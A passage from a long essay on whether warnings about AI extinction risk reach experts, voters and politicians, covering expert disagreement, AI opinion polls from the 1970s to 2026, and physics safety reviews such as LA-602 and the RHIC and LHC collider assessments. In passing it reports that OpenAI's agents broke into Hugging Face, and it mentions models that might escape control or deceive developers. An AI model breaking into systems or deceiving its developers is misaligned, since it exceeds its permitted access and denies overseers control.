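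LeCun also doubted that language models could ever reach human-level intelligence, because they learn from text and understand little about the physical world. In 2015, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep-learning team, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison was reasonable then, but it is much weaker now that AI does a growing share of the research that produces new AI. LeCun may still be right that machines need another approach to understand the physical world, but a system without that understanding can still do great harm through computer networks.

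The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to count, no accepted theory from which to calculate the risk, and no way to check whether a forecaster is good at predicting such events. AI Impacts replies that policy depends on guesses about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about exact figures. If one change of wording can turn 5% into 10%, no government should base a budget on the difference. But even if the surveys are poor forecasts, they show that researchers in the field are far from confident that their work is safe, which is a good reason to check.

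Others suspect that talk of extinction is advertising that makes a company's product sound powerful, or that it distracts from harm AI is already doing. The first suspicion is fair when a chief executive is speaking, but it does not explain why AI Impacts found median risk estimates of at least 5% among researchers in universities as well as in companies. More than half of Grace and colleagues' respondents thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern, so the researchers who estimated the risk of extinction were not ignoring nearer problems.

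Sinick's hope depends partly on whether sceptics would change their minds if they knew more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Omohundro's argument. Hearing the arguments may make people worry, in which case greater salience should increase concern, but the pattern could also arise because people who already worry have more reason to read about safety. LeCun and McCarthy both knew the arguments well and were not persuaded.

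## Public opinion and political attention

Sinick expected concern about AI danger to reach political leaders through the scientists who advise them. In a democracy it can also reach them through voters, if voters care enough. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that when the public does not rank an issue highly, policy depends mainly on elites and institutions. Even people who are concerned about a danger may care much more about the price of food. Pollsters usually ask separately whether people have heard of a danger, whether it worries them and how they rank it, and the answers differ greatly.

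### Polls about computers in the 1970s

The earliest polls were about computers in general. A 1970 study found that North Americans saw them either as "beneficial tools of mankind" or as "awesome thinking machines", according to *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, an article from about a decade later. The second phrase suggests that Turing's idea of a thinking machine had reached ordinary people, though they could have been in awe of computers without fearing them.

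In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS) and *Time* magazine sponsored a survey of adults, and four years later the magazine *Creative Computing* repeated some of its questions. *Creative Computing*'s *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) gives the answers of 843 people in the United States and Germany. Among adults, 37% agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number, down from 54% in 1971. About 92% thought nobody could escape computers' influence, almost the same as in 1971. David Ahl, who wrote the article, found most people "remarkably optimistic". About 85% expected computers to improve education.

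The magazine classed four of its 17 questions as being about the threat to society: whether people could escape the influence of computers, whether computer predictions swayed elections, whether computers dehumanised people and whether they isolated their users. Two more were about jobs, and roughly a quarter of respondents thought computers would take more jobs than they created. None of these six questions was about machines acting against people's wishes. Michie had asked computer scientists about that a few years earlier, so the idea was available to anyone writing a poll. Its absence from the threat questions is some evidence that the people who wrote them were not thinking much about AI danger in Sinick's sense. The poll doesn't show how the public would have answered such a question.

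The apparent fall in worry between 1971 and 1975 may not be real either. A third of the 843 respondents had training or experience in computing, and a computer magazine probably attracted people who liked computers. *A survey of attitudes toward computers* reports a later Australian survey in which people were much less cheerful, and worried about unemployment, dehumanisation and the control that computers could exercise over their lives. The last worry resembles Wiener's, but respondents might just as easily have been thinking of government databases.

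### How concern has changed since 2021

In 2021, the Pew Research Center began asking US adults whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited. The share who said it did was 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% in August 2023 and 50% in 2025. Nearly all the increase came in the nine months after ChatGPT's launch. That fits Barnett's view that impressive models alarmed people more than campaigns did, although the pause letter and the extinction statement came out in the same months.

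In a February 2026 Pew survey, more American adults expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next twenty years than a positive one (Pew Research Center, *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative*, 2026). *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (2026), a summary of the survey on the news site AInauten, gives the figures as 40% and 16%. It adds that 49% of adults were using AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024.

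In Gallup's series with Bentley University, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026 (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). AI became far more capable throughout that time, so capability alone cannot explain the pattern. Over the last two years of the series, the share who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70%. People may have felt better informed both as they became less worried and as they became more worried again.

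The change among young adults was much larger. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% to 47%. They are heavy users of chatbots, so familiarity has not reassured them. But respondents could have taken "harm" to mean worse education or lost jobs as easily as a catastrophe.

Even worry about jobs declines as the questions become more personal. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. In June 2026, 53% worried that AI could put someone in their household out of work (The Star, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 2026). Only 27% of workers feared that technology would make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, 2026). The three polls asked different questions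 of different groups, but the drop is so large that wording probably doesn't explain all of it.

Almost all of this evidence is American, and Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) places the United States near the top of 32 countries for pessimism about AI's effects on disinformation and jobs. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries, though worry was high in the West. British opinion seems to have moved in the American direction by September 2026, judging by the title of YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

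### After the calls to slow down

Three large polls happened to be well timed to measure the effect of the warnings from AI company leaders in mid-September 2026. Reuters reported on an Ipsos poll that ended eight days after Amodei's essay. A poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, followed a few days later, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) described its results. The third was Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

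| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September | Had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight | 69% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI is having a negative impact on society | 39% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
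| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives | 53% |
| Quinnipiac | Companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development | 86% |

The first figure is the best evidence that knowledge of the danger had spread. People tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but even if a third of the 69% did so, nearly half of American adults had followed an argument about the pace of AI research. Nothing comparable could have happened in 1956, or probably in 2013.

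The 39% was the highest figure in a series that began only in March 2026. The increase from 36% in August could be due to chance, since the poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points. Only 11% thought AI's impact was positive. Reuters described the rest as unsure or not answering, but according to Ipsos' comparison of countries, most Americans call AI's impact on society mixed. Many of the remaining half may therefore have had an opinion that was neither positive nor negative.

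Quinnipiac's 73% combines 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially" threaten human survival. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could honestly say they were concerned. The result isn't directly comparable with a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, in which 61% of Americans said AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). Reuters/Ipsos asked what people believed possible, while Quinnipiac asked how concerned they were. Trippenbach and colleagues found that concern about losing control of AI had held steady at around 60% in various polls up to 2025. This general kind of concern was already widespread three years before company leaders called for a slowdown, and it's unclear how much the events of 2026 added to it.

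Some answers hardly changed. The share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 53%, was about the same as in Quinnipiac's March poll. If AInauten's summary is correct, 63% of adults told Pew in February that AI was advancing too fast, compared with 64% in AP-NORC's September poll. Between those two polls, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the heads of the largest companies asked for a slower pace. Perhaps the warnings only confirmed what most people already thought. They may also have made the same people more certain, which a yes-or-no question cannot measure.

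Quinnipiac also found that 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing it. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. But majorities of both parties thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

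### Where AI ranks among other worries

Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, mentioned the robots in *Terminator* and said that people relate to them. His main worry about AI was that self-driving trucks would take his job, and he said there was nothing he could do to control it. Theusch knew about the danger and gave it some credence, but he had more immediate concerns. Polls in which people rank problems suggest that most Americans are like him.

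Each month Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* groups their answers into categories. The category closest to AI, "Advancement of computers/technology", accounted for 1% or less every month from March to September 2026. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration.

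This is an imperfect measure of how AI danger ranks. Someone who fears losing her job to AI may answer "unemployment", and Gallup would count her answer there. The September poll began on the 1st, so many respondents probably answered before Amodei's essay appeared on the 12th. Neither problem seems large enough to hide a major change, because only 1% of respondents named unemployment in September, and 1% named technology in August, soon after the attack on Hugging Face.

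Pollsters get a very different result when they offer AI as an option. Chapman University asks Americans every year how much they fear each item on a long list. In 2026 they feared AI's possible effects on politics or the economy more than climate change, cyberterrorism or running short of money, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). The two results are compatible because the Chapman survey measures concern, whereas Gallup's open question is much closer to a measure of salience. People recognise AI as frightening when they see it on a list, but very few think of it when they have to supply the answer themselves.

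In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. These respondents also considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment, although 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs.

The ranking had not visibly changed by the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. In late October, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and a war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that on election day about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues, including immigration, health, the war and AI.

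### What people search for

Search data can measure public attention without a survey. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the 2023 British summit on AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose as newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family blamed a chatbot.

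Search data has serious limits. Services such as Google Trends usually show how popular a phrase was relative to its own peak or to other phrases on the same chart, rather than the number of searches, so a phrase that thousands of people typed can look like zero beside a popular one. The results also depend on the phrase, because a frightened person is more likely to type "will AI kill us" than "AI extinction", and by 2026 might ask a chatbot instead. A search does not necessarily show concern either, since students and journalists look things up too. Nerlich found, for example, that searches for "superintelligence" spiked when a film of that name came out.

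The timing of the 2025 rise is still informative because the figure for the same phrase, measured in the same way, barely rose after warnings from hundreds of experts but rose after one boy's death. His death was a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that draws public and political attention to a problem.

### Testing which warnings move people

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which warnings would make people likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions each. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything as very important.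 On average, each person saw each message about three times.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Those about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. It did slightly better among 18- to 24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth of the six themes.

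They offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth will be, and they engage less with dangers that they cannot connect to their own lives. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an obvious counterexample, and they accept that it affected public opinion and policy. They reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered the Second World War. This reply supports their third explanation but weakens the first, because if people simply avoided reminders of death, they should have avoided the film too.

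The test measured only relative appeal, so a message about extinction that lost to one about jobs might still persuade many people who saw nothing else. Each theme had three messages, so a single poor one could greatly lower the theme's result. This happened with mental health, where one message described a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, respondents picked mental-health messages as best and worst about equally often. Choosing the most compelling message also doesn't show that someone would contact a representative. In focus groups, people who cared a great deal about jobs rarely connected the risk to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

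Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want the public to demand action on AI, so they were looking for a message that works. But they were probably not biased against the extinction theme, since they take the risk seriously and write that early warnings of "mortal danger" moved them to act. A bigger doubt is whether the result still holds, because the test took place almost a year before the heads of AI companies began warning on the evening news about loss of control.

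They propose raising AI's political importance through jobs and children, and using the resulting pressure to get measures against AI risks in general. Whether this would help with the gravest risks depends on what people demand. A law requiring independent safety standards could cover both chatbots for children and models that might escape control. Retraining schemes and age limits are more natural responses to concerns about jobs and children, but they would not reveal whether a model deceives its developers.

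### Attention in legislatures and the midterm campaign

In May 2023 Sam Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee at one of the first big hearings on AI. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have had in mind the effect on jobs.

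Counts of political activity cannot reveal such misunderstandings. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 found 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, up from 1,557 the year before and more than nine times as many as in 2016. These include mentions unrelated to danger, such as ministers praising a national AI strategy. In a count of bills, one that promotes AI in farming counts the same as one that requires safety tests, so neither measure shows what share of political attention goes to AI danger.

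In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine closed meetings on AI between senators and outside experts. One of the nine, or about 11%, was about risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios". By comparison, Allaham and colleagues found an existential risk in 2.8% of AI news articles. The comparison is rough and nine meetings are a tiny sample, but it suggests that some politicians were hearing more about the gravest dangers than newspaper readers were.

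Three years later, in April 2026, only 6% of senior Capitol Hill staff named AI or data centres among the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterms, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Democratic and Republican staff gave almost the same answers about AI.

AI was more prominent in the campaign than the staff had expected, mainly in connection with everyday concerns. The data centres that run AI became an issue in several major races. In a Gallup poll that spring, seven in ten Americans opposed building one in their area, and 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Candidates of both parties also campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *The 2026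 Midterms and AI* (2026). These are close to the themes that did best in the message test.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), by the news site Transformer, found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and those that favoured safety did well, and Transformer thought this had made strong AI legislation much more likely.

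Politicians may therefore act on an issue that few voters put first. When 86% of the public favours independent safety standards and 9% opposes them, a legislator risks little by voting in favour. But the issue's low priority also makes it easier for lobbyists to strip a bill of its strongest provisions, because voters who do not follow the details are unlikely to notice. Voters also had no obvious champion on the issue. About four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of it.

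Opposition to data centres is the most intense form of public concern about AI, but it has little to do with checking AI models for risks. If a county refuses planning permission because of noise, the developer may have to build elsewhere, but nobody will have examined what the models run there might do.

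## What a careful check of a catastrophic risk involves: cases from physics

Finding out whether an activity could kill everyone is specialised work, and physicists have had to do it several times. Sinick, quoted in *Elites and AI*, gave the Manhattan Project as an example of too little double-checking. Its physicists considered whether the first atomic bombs might ignite the atmosphere. They did more checking than he thought, but because the project was secret, nobody outside it could look for their mistakes.

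### Could a bomb ignite the air?

The fear was of nuclear fusion, not ordinary fire. In a 1991 interview, published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, described how it arose. In 1942 Edward Teller asked a group of about eight physicists at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the nitrogen in the air. If the explosion made two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they would release energy, which might make their neighbours fuse too, and so on through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, since their electric charges push them apart, and found it "incredibly unlikely". Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who did a much fuller calculation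 at Los Alamos.

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report known as LA-602. They compared how fast burning air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it. Fusing nuclei heat the nuclei around them, which pass energy to electrons, which radiate it away. The radiation escapes because air is so transparent. Where the three physicists did not know a quantity, they deliberately chose a value that made ignition look more likely. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react every time they touched. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, but heating enough air to the temperature where the margin was smallest would have taken the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material.

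LA-602 is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico. Popular accounts often get the date wrong. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) puts the report about six months before the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but it remains unpublished, so it is unclear how much of the 1946 argument existed before the test. In October 1945 Teller told Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because their conclusions then rested "on longer extrapolations from known facts". He was trying to reassure Fermi about the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to exaggerate the earlier doubt.

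In 1946 the argument still had gaps. The three physicists ended by acknowledging a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and called further work "highly desirable". A few months earlier Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who studied high pressures, had written to Bethe to warn him that an underwater bomb test might ignite the sea. Bridgman knew little nuclear physics, but he thought the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe would look "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. His letter may have prompted LA-602, though the only evidence for this is the timing.

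### Compton's "three in a million"

The story is best known for a figure from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 interview with Compton for the magazine *American Weekly*. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003), Buck reported that Compton would have cancelled the bomb test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is one-ninth as large.

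Neither figure has any known basis. LA-602 gives no probability and nothing from which to calculate one. In 1976 Bethe wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In 2000 he told Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, that Compton had probably made the number up "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large". Kent points out that Compton apparently never corrected the interview, although it made him look as if he had gambled with the whole world. Compton may therefore have said something like what Buck reported, but the number is not evidence of the risk the physicists thought they were taking.

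Bethe also told Horgan that Compton had seen neither Bethe's calculations nor Konopinski's better ones. If so, Compton never read the work that answered his question, even though he was senior enough for Oppenheimer to alert him in person.

Sinick therefore understated the amount of double-checking, since Bethe and Konopinski each did calculations and other physicists discussed them. But everyone involved was helping to build the bomb, and Teller, who had raised the alarm, also helped to write the answer. The project was secret, so public attention played no part until 1975, when the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley warned readers of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about an "ultimate catastrophe" and asked for new calculations on a modern computer. Bethe and others were scornful, but in 1979 two scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory published a more thorough analysis, apparently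 in response. They found that igniting even a sea with twenty times the real amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, would take a 20-million-megaton bomb.

### A competent calculation that failed

On 1 March 1954 the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg explain in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that the designers had left out the contribution of lithium-7, a fuel ingredient that turned out to supply most of the energy.

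These designers worked in one of the most exact sciences, knew that lives were at stake, and understood the relevant theory. Ord and colleagues class their mistake as a failure of the model, meaning the simplified description of what happens in a particular case. A calculation can also fail because of an error in the arithmetic or the software, as when a mix-up between metric and imperial units destroyed a NASA spacecraft in 1999. It can also fail because the underlying theory is incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from inside.

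Castle Bravo shows a limit of the method that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller used. Choosing the most dangerous value for each unknown quantity protects against errors in those quantities, but not against a reaction that nobody has considered. As a precaution, they rightly looked beyond nitrogen, for example at hydrogen from steam. A wide margin also helps. Castle Bravo's yield was roughly two to four times the prediction, an error that could invalidate a safety argument with a twofold margin but not one with a thousandfold margin.

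### The RHIC review

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, traces the safety review to a letter in *Scientific American* from a reader who feared that the machine would make black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but that it might make strangelets, hypothetical specks of matter containing particles called strange quarks. In the worst case, a strangelet might convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Wilczek thought such a disaster "not plausible", but journalists began asking about it, and Brookhaven's director appointed four physicists to investigate.

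One of the four was Wilczek. Another, Robert Jaffe, told a student newspaper that the director had to respond even to an "absurd" question, because ignoring it would damage the laboratory's reputation. Richard Posner, a federal judge who wrote a book about catastrophic risks, observed that all four either planned to take part in the experiments or wanted the results for their own theories. They were clearly competent but not independent, though a fully independent panel would have been hard to find, because most people who understood strangelets would have wanted to see the data.

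*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, relied mainly on theory. For a catastrophe to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and tiny pieces of it, called strangelets, would have to last long enough to be dangerous. The RHIC collider would also have to be able to make strangelets, and they would have to carry a negative charge so that they attracted ordinary nuclei. The review gave reasons to think each of these conditions unlikely. It also used evidence from the Moon, which has been hit for billions of years by cosmic rays, fast particles from space that include some heavy nuclei. If these collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should no longer exist.

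Three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, reached the same conclusion by considering stars. Dangerous strangelets from collisions in space would end up inside stars and make them explode more often than astronomers observe. The two arguments had different weaknesses. The argument from the Moon's survival holds only if iron nuclei, which are common in cosmic rays, collide in much the same way as gold nuclei. The argument from stars fails if strangelets decay before they reach a star but survive long enough in a laboratory to do harm. Each group discussed the weakness in the other's argument, which was more useful than simple agreement. But CERN was planning similar experiments, so it had an interest in the same answer.

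Both groups also misdescribed their own results. On one set of assumptions, the Moon's survival showed only that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth was no more than about 1 in 10,000 over ten years. The Brookhaven panel called this "a comfortable margin of error". The CERN physicists wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but their limit on the risk was about 1 in 500 million per year, which would allow a high chance of disaster over that time.

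These numbers are upper limits, and the true risk could have been zero, but they were still too high to be comfortable. After Kent objected, the Brookhaven panel refined its calculation to 1 in 100,000, deleted the word "comfortable" and said it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the government had approved the experiment partly on the strength of the original version. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get approval again, and in April 2003 its website still linked to the uncorrected report.

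Another flaw went unnoticed until 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only observe that their own planet has survived, because nobody would be left on a destroyed one. The Earth's survival so far is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They allowed for this effect and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held, but the published argument for it had been incomplete.

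### The LHC reviews

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was to reach much higher energies, and the main worry this time was black holes. In 2003 a panel that CERN described as independent found no danger. According to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), the panel relied on the theory that tiny black holes evaporate almost at once, which no experiment has directly confirmed. Critics soon asked what would happen if they did not evaporate. Questions from journalists and the public in 2007 led CERN's management to set up a second group, which published *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). This group was less independent than the first, because four of its five members worked in CERN's own theory division and the first version of their report listed the fifth there too.

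Its physics was better, however. Cosmic rays hit the Earth with more energy than the LHC can produce, but any black holes they made might move fast enough to fly straight through the planet. Black holes from the LHC's head-on collisions might be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Michelangelo Mangano, a member of the second group, worked out how fast a trapped black hole would grow. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, it could consume the Earth in as little as 300,000 years. They looked for objects dense enough to have stopped the fast black holes, and found eight white dwarf stars of the right mass, age and magnetic field. If the LHC could make dangerous black holes, cosmic rays should have destroyed those stars long ago.

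Public concern seems to have helped here, because Giddings said he took on the work after his earlier paper on making black holes raised so many questions. Johnson complains that Ellis and colleagues then oversold the result by writing that nature had already done the equivalent of a hundred thousand LHC programmes on Earth "and the planet still exists". This complaint is only partly fair, because they explained elsewhere why the difference in speed mattered and why the dense stars were needed. But a journalist looking for a quotation would probably have chosen the line about the Earth.

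### How small is small enough?

Kent complained more broadly that nobody had settled in advance how unlikely a catastrophe had to be. He suggested multiplying the probability by the number of people who would die. The CERN physicists' main limit for RHIC was 2 in 100 million over ten years. With six billion people alive, that gives 120 expected deaths. The revised limit from the Moon, 1 in 100,000, gives 60,000. Kent argued that no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public, so neither limit was reassuring by itself. Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN group, called the multiplication "absurd".

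Multiplying the probability of a loss by its size is standard in risk analysis. If anything it is lenient, because most people would rather accept a small certain loss than a small chance of losing everything, even when the expected loss is the same. Kent also compared the limits with British rules for nuclear waste, which allowed a risk of about one in a million per year for accidents that might kill a handful of people. Applying the same standard to all of humanity gives a maximum risk of about one in a million billion per year. Counting future generations would make that limit millions of times stricter.

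Some officials preferred what Kent calls the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent replied that a company killing 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually. A better objection is that his method ignores the benefits of research. Kent partly accepted this, but noted that the laboratories had called the risk negligible rather than arguing that the benefits justified it.

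His criticism applies only to the numerical limits, and the Brookhaven panel had always considered its theoretical argument sufficient. His own standard is also hard to meet, because no argument can show that a risk is below one in a million billion unless it is almost impossibly reliable.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Ord and colleagues, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expressed this difficulty as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

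P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the only number a safety report can give. P(not A) is the chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and P(X|not A) is the chance of catastrophe if it does.

Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion, that one such argument in a thousand is flawed, and that the chance of disaster is one in a thousand when the argument is flawed. The first half of the formula gives 0.000000001 × 0.999, or just under one in a billion. The second gives 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Lowering the report's estimate to one in a trillion would therefore barely change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific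 Research* (2017) gives a figure from a talk by Mangano at Oxford, less than one in 10 to the power of 40, and using that estimate would barely change the total either.

It is reasonable to assume that at least one argument in a thousand is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers got the same scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The CERN argument about RHIC had about 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error in the argument.

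The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and the result depends heavily on that estimate. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so finding a flaw does not make disaster likely. The table keeps the report's estimate at one in a billion and varies the other two numbers.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
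| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | About 2 in a billion |

A physicist who thought strangelets far-fetched before reading any safety report could reasonably choose the third row. Ord and colleagues thought that such confidence needed its own argument, and that the LHC's defenders had not supplied one. They accepted that the formula cannot rule out disaster from any action, even dropping a pencil. But nobody knows how dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous. Physicists had, however, described ways that colliders might cause a disaster.

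The last row shows the effect of adding a second argument. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for combining arguments in this way. Giddings and Mangano argued that black holes should decay, that any stable ones should carry an electric charge that would have trapped them in the Earth or the Sun, and that dense stars would reveal the danger if both of those arguments failed. But arguments are rarely unrelated. If two of them share an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the total in that row rises to about one in ten million. Starting again with a different theory is therefore a better check than having a colleague reread the same calculation.

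### Finding mistakes and acting on them

Ord and colleagues also recommended that one team assess the risk and another argue that the danger is real. Kent had asked for a devil's advocate group in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. Neither collider had such a group. Kent, Tegmark and Bostrom found errors on their own initiative, which they could do because the collider physicists had published their reasoning. Los Alamos had kept its reasoning secret, so its only critics were colleagues and the occasional consultant.

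Finding an error did not give anyone the power to act on it. The reader whose letter had started the RHIC controversy sued in 1999 and 2000, but the courts never considered whether the risk was acceptable. By 2016, according to Johnson, Brookhaven had extended the programme beyond its planned ten years, collided copper and uranium as well as gold, and greatly increased the number of collisions, all without a new safety assessment.

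Press attention had been enough to get both colliders reviewed before they started, which partly supports Sinick's hope. But it also gave the laboratories a strong reason to want a reassuring answer. Mangano said most of the governments funding CERN were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place". Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist who found weaknesses in both RHIC papers, thought most of the colleagues he consulted cared more about public relations than about presenting the facts objectively. Reporters covered the reassuring conclusions about RHIC in 1999, but did not return to the story when Kent showed that both groups had misstated their own results.

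## How attention to a danger leads to prevention, and when it does not

Political scientists have long studied why attention to a problem comes and goes, and what governments do while the attention lasts. They have mostly looked at ordinary domestic policy, but their theories can also explain some of what happened with larger dangers.

### From the news to the voters

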